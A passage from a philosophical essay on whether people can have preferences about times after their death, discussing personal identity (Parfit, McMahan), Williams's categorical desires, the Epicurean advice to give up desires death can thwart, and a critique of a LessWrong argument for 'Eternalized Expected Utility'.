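The example of the bridge in Peru suggests that people can have preferences about what happens in a place where they are absent. This counts against turning the limit into a general rule that nobody can have preferences about a time when they don't exist. A sceptic who defends that rule has to explain why absence from a time is different from absence from a place.

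People care about what happens in other places, not just about the news that arrives from there, so the news can't be the explanation. If they cared only about the news, a mother at work would be indifferent to whether someone at the nursery hurt her baby, as long as she never found out.

A better answer is that the mother still exists while her baby is at the nursery, so someone holds the preference at the time it concerns. This avoids the problem of the closed door, but it mostly repeats the rule instead of defending it, and the rule looks doubtful when applied to the past. A woman can hope that her grandfather, who died before she was born, never informed on his neighbours. Her hope can't guide any choice, since it is too late to influence him, but it is a preference about a time when she didn't exist.

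The comparison with space counts against the claim that preferences about the time after death are impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone must have them. Many people care little about what happens in distant countries, and the comparison doesn't show that their indifference is inconsistent.

### Which changes count as the end of a person?

Applying a rule that limits people's preferences to the time when they exist requires knowing when they stop existing. Suppose Marta learns that dementia will destroy her memory and personality five years before her body dies. She wants her husband not to be lonely during those years. If a person is a living organism, she will still exist then, and the rule allows her preference. If a person's survival depends on memory and personality, she will not, and the rule excludes it. If she thinks the two theories equally likely, perhaps the rule implies that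 she should give his loneliness half its usual weight. It is hard to believe that her concern for her husband should depend on a dispute about what a person is.

The rule gives stranger results under other theories of identity. Some philosophers regard a person as a series of momentary selves. If the holder of a preference is one of these selves, the rule forbids it to care about tomorrow. If a person instead includes anyone in the future who is similar enough, the rule allows preferences about times long after the present body has died.

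Even when the facts are clear, it can be hard to say whether someone has survived. In an example of Parfit's, which McMahan calls Division in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, a man's body is fatally injured, and a surgeon transplants one half of his brain into each of his two brothers, whose own cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. Both halves stay conscious throughout. A person can survive with half a brain, so the man would apparently have survived either transplant on its own. But the two people who wake up are different people, so he can't be both of them. Parfit concludes that the original man no longer exists, although he has kept most of what matters in survival.

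If the man could care only about times when he existed, then before the operation he would have to be indifferent to whether anyone tortured both patients afterwards, which seems absurd. McMahan agrees with Parfit that self-interested concern doesn't depend on identity. In his view, it depends on connections such as memory and lasting desires, and on continuity of consciousness in the same working brain. These relations come in degrees, so a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on its size and on how strongly the person is related to whoever will receive it. If we multiply the two, a benefit of 10 units is worth 9 when the strength of the relation is 0.9, and 4 when it is 0.4.

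This gives the defender of a limit a good reply to the problem of vagueness. In real life, as McMahan notes, these relations hold only within a single person's life, so their strength after an ordinary death is zero. The boundary can therefore be blurred and still settle most cases. There may be no exact day on which Marta ceases to exist, but she will clearly have done so by 2100.

However, the relations McMahan describes explain concern for oneself. He says that if a perfect replica replaced him, he would have no self-interested reason to care about its future, though he might care for other reasons. Marta's concern for her husband is one such reason, and it never depended on her being the person who would feel lonely. Uncertainty about what she is therefore affects her own prospects but not her wish for him.

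### Desires that depend on being alive

Many ordinary desires end with the person who has them. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from those that aren't, which he called categorical. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants to die may still want food and clothing if she has to go on living, but these desires give her no reason to stay alive. A father committed to bringing up his daughter does have such a reason, because he can bring her up only if he survives.

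Categorical desires needn't be about the time after death. A novelist may want to live long enough to finish her book. Her desire is categorical, but an alive-only function can represent it, because if two histories are the same until she dies, she has written the same number of pages in both. The table applies both tests to some desires a father might have.

| Desire | Conditional on his being alive? | Can events after his death fulfil it? |
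|---|---|---|
| To have a warm coat next winter | Yes | No |
| To have company on Sundays | Yes | No |
| To finish writing a novel | No | No |
| To bring up his daughter himself | No | No |
| That his daughter does well | No | Yes |

Only the last desire requires a posthumous term. The father could want his daughter to do well only while he was alive, but most parents' desires don't seem to be conditional in this way. Parfit observes that when we help someone in need, our reason is usually the need and not our wish to help. A young child's needs continue after her father's death and may grow because of it. This is why parents name guardians and buy life insurance, which pays out only after they die.

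Parfit counts desires about what happens after we die among the clearest examples of desires that don't depend on our still having them. He expected death to be the end of him, so his own desires about the time after it couldn't be conditional on his still having them then. One was a strong desire that Venice never be destroyed.

Love for one person can include desires of both kinds. A husband may want his wife to have no other partner while he is alive and hope that she will remarry after his death. His wish for her fidelity stops at death because it concerns the marriage they share, so nobody would call that limit arbitrary. Victor's limit is harder to defend because his daughter's pain isn't something they share in this way.

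### The advice to give up desires that death can thwart

Epicurus aimed at complete tranquillity, and someone with the same aim might try to give up every desire that death could thwart. The encyclopedia calls this "thanatizing" one's desires, after the Greek word for death. A person can drop such a desire or add a condition to it, for example by wanting a project to succeed if they live, rather than whether or not they live.

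The encyclopedia objects that this can backfire. Death can harm people by thwarting their desires, but also by preventing them from forming and fulfilling new ones. To escape that loss too, someone would have to avoid every desire whose fulfilment would have benefited them, which would deprive them of the same goods that death would have taken. The encyclopedia does recommend a moderate version, in which people avoid goals they can't possibly achieve in a normal lifetime.

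The advice also has an odd effect on desires about other people. If a father adds "if I live" to his wish that his daughter should do well, he ends up with Victor's preferences. Yet his original wish was less vulnerable to his death than many of his others. If he dies tomorrow, he will never finish his novel, but his daughter may still do well. A person who wanted desires that could be fulfilled after their death might therefore do better to care more about that time. Epicurus does not seem to have added the condition himself, since he provided for his friend's children in his will.

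Such a desire isn't unreasonable just because giving it up would make someone calmer. The person has to judge the change by their present preferences, as the chess-playing agent did when it considered replacing its utility function. Suppose a father values his daughter's future security at 50 units and knows that he will protect it only if he goes on caring about it. Worrying about her reduces his comfort by 10 units. Becoming indifferent would therefore leave him 40 units worse off by his present utility function. The change would be worthwhile only if the worry reduced his comfort by more than he valued her security, or if he could first arrange her security and then stop worrying.

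### "Eternalized expected utility"

*An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, a recent essay posted to LessWrong, argues that even a purely selfish person like Bob should give some weight to experiences after their death, because they can't be sure those experiences won't be their own. It calls the resulting theory "Eternalized Expected Utility". LessWrong's automated filter rejected the essay under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models. The author says ChatGPT did some editing and rewriting, and describes the argument as speculative and not formally proven.

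The argument has four premises:

- *Reductionism.* Personal identity is nothing over and above physical, psychological or functional relations.
- *Two remaining theories.* Reductionism leaves a choice between closed individualism, on which each subject of experience is separate, and open individualism, on which all conscious beings are in some sense the same subject.
- *No evidence from experience.* Nobody can experience the absence of experience. From the inside, a person can't tell in advance whether death will bring oblivion, a repetition of the same life, or experience as someone else.
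- *Uncertainty about identity counts.* A rational agent can't dismiss open individualism, and must treat uncertainty about identity like any other uncertainty in an expected-utility calculation.

The essay concludes that a selfish agent should add a term for "self as others" to the utility of its own future. If *c* is the probability that other people's experiences are also the agent's own, we can write the total as

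EU = U(own future) + c × U(others' experiences)

Suppose Bob can gain 1 unit by burying waste that will cause other people 1,000 units of suffering after his death. If *c* is 1 per cent, his expected loss is 10 units, and he should not bury it. If *c* is one in 100,000, his expected loss is 0.01 units, and he should. The result depends on the size of *c*, but the essay moves from the claim that the probability can't be zero to the claim that it can't be negligible.

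Even a small probability may also imply more than is plausible. If Bob gives open individualism a chance of one in a million and adds up the experiences of eight billion people, together they weigh as much as 8,000 Bobs. His own interests would then hardly count. According to the essay, total altruism does not follow, because people have to look after themselves in order to act at all. But that gives Bob a reason to stay alive and healthy only as a means to helping everyone else.

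The weakest premise is that the lack of first-person evidence leaves the question open. Nobody experiences dreamless sleep as it happens, yet people are confident that they slept without dreaming last night because they have other evidence. There is similar evidence about death, since brain damage impairs consciousness and anaesthetics can suspend it. Bob can reasonably think it very likely that his experience will end, even if he isn't certain.

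Reductionism also counts against the argument. If identity consists only in relations such as memory and continuity of consciousness, and Bob knows that none of them connects him to a stranger born in 2100, then there is no further fact that could leave him uncertain whether the stranger's pain will be his. McMahan, who accepts a form of reductionism, sees no basis for self-interested concern even about an exact replica, and the stranger would be much less closely related to Bob than a replica would.

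If the argument succeeded, it would also change the question, because Bob's death would not be the permanent end of him. Like a believer in reincarnation, he would have reason to care about the next century because he might be around to experience it. And since the argument covers only experiences, it would give him no reason to want a wood to stand where nobody would ever see it.
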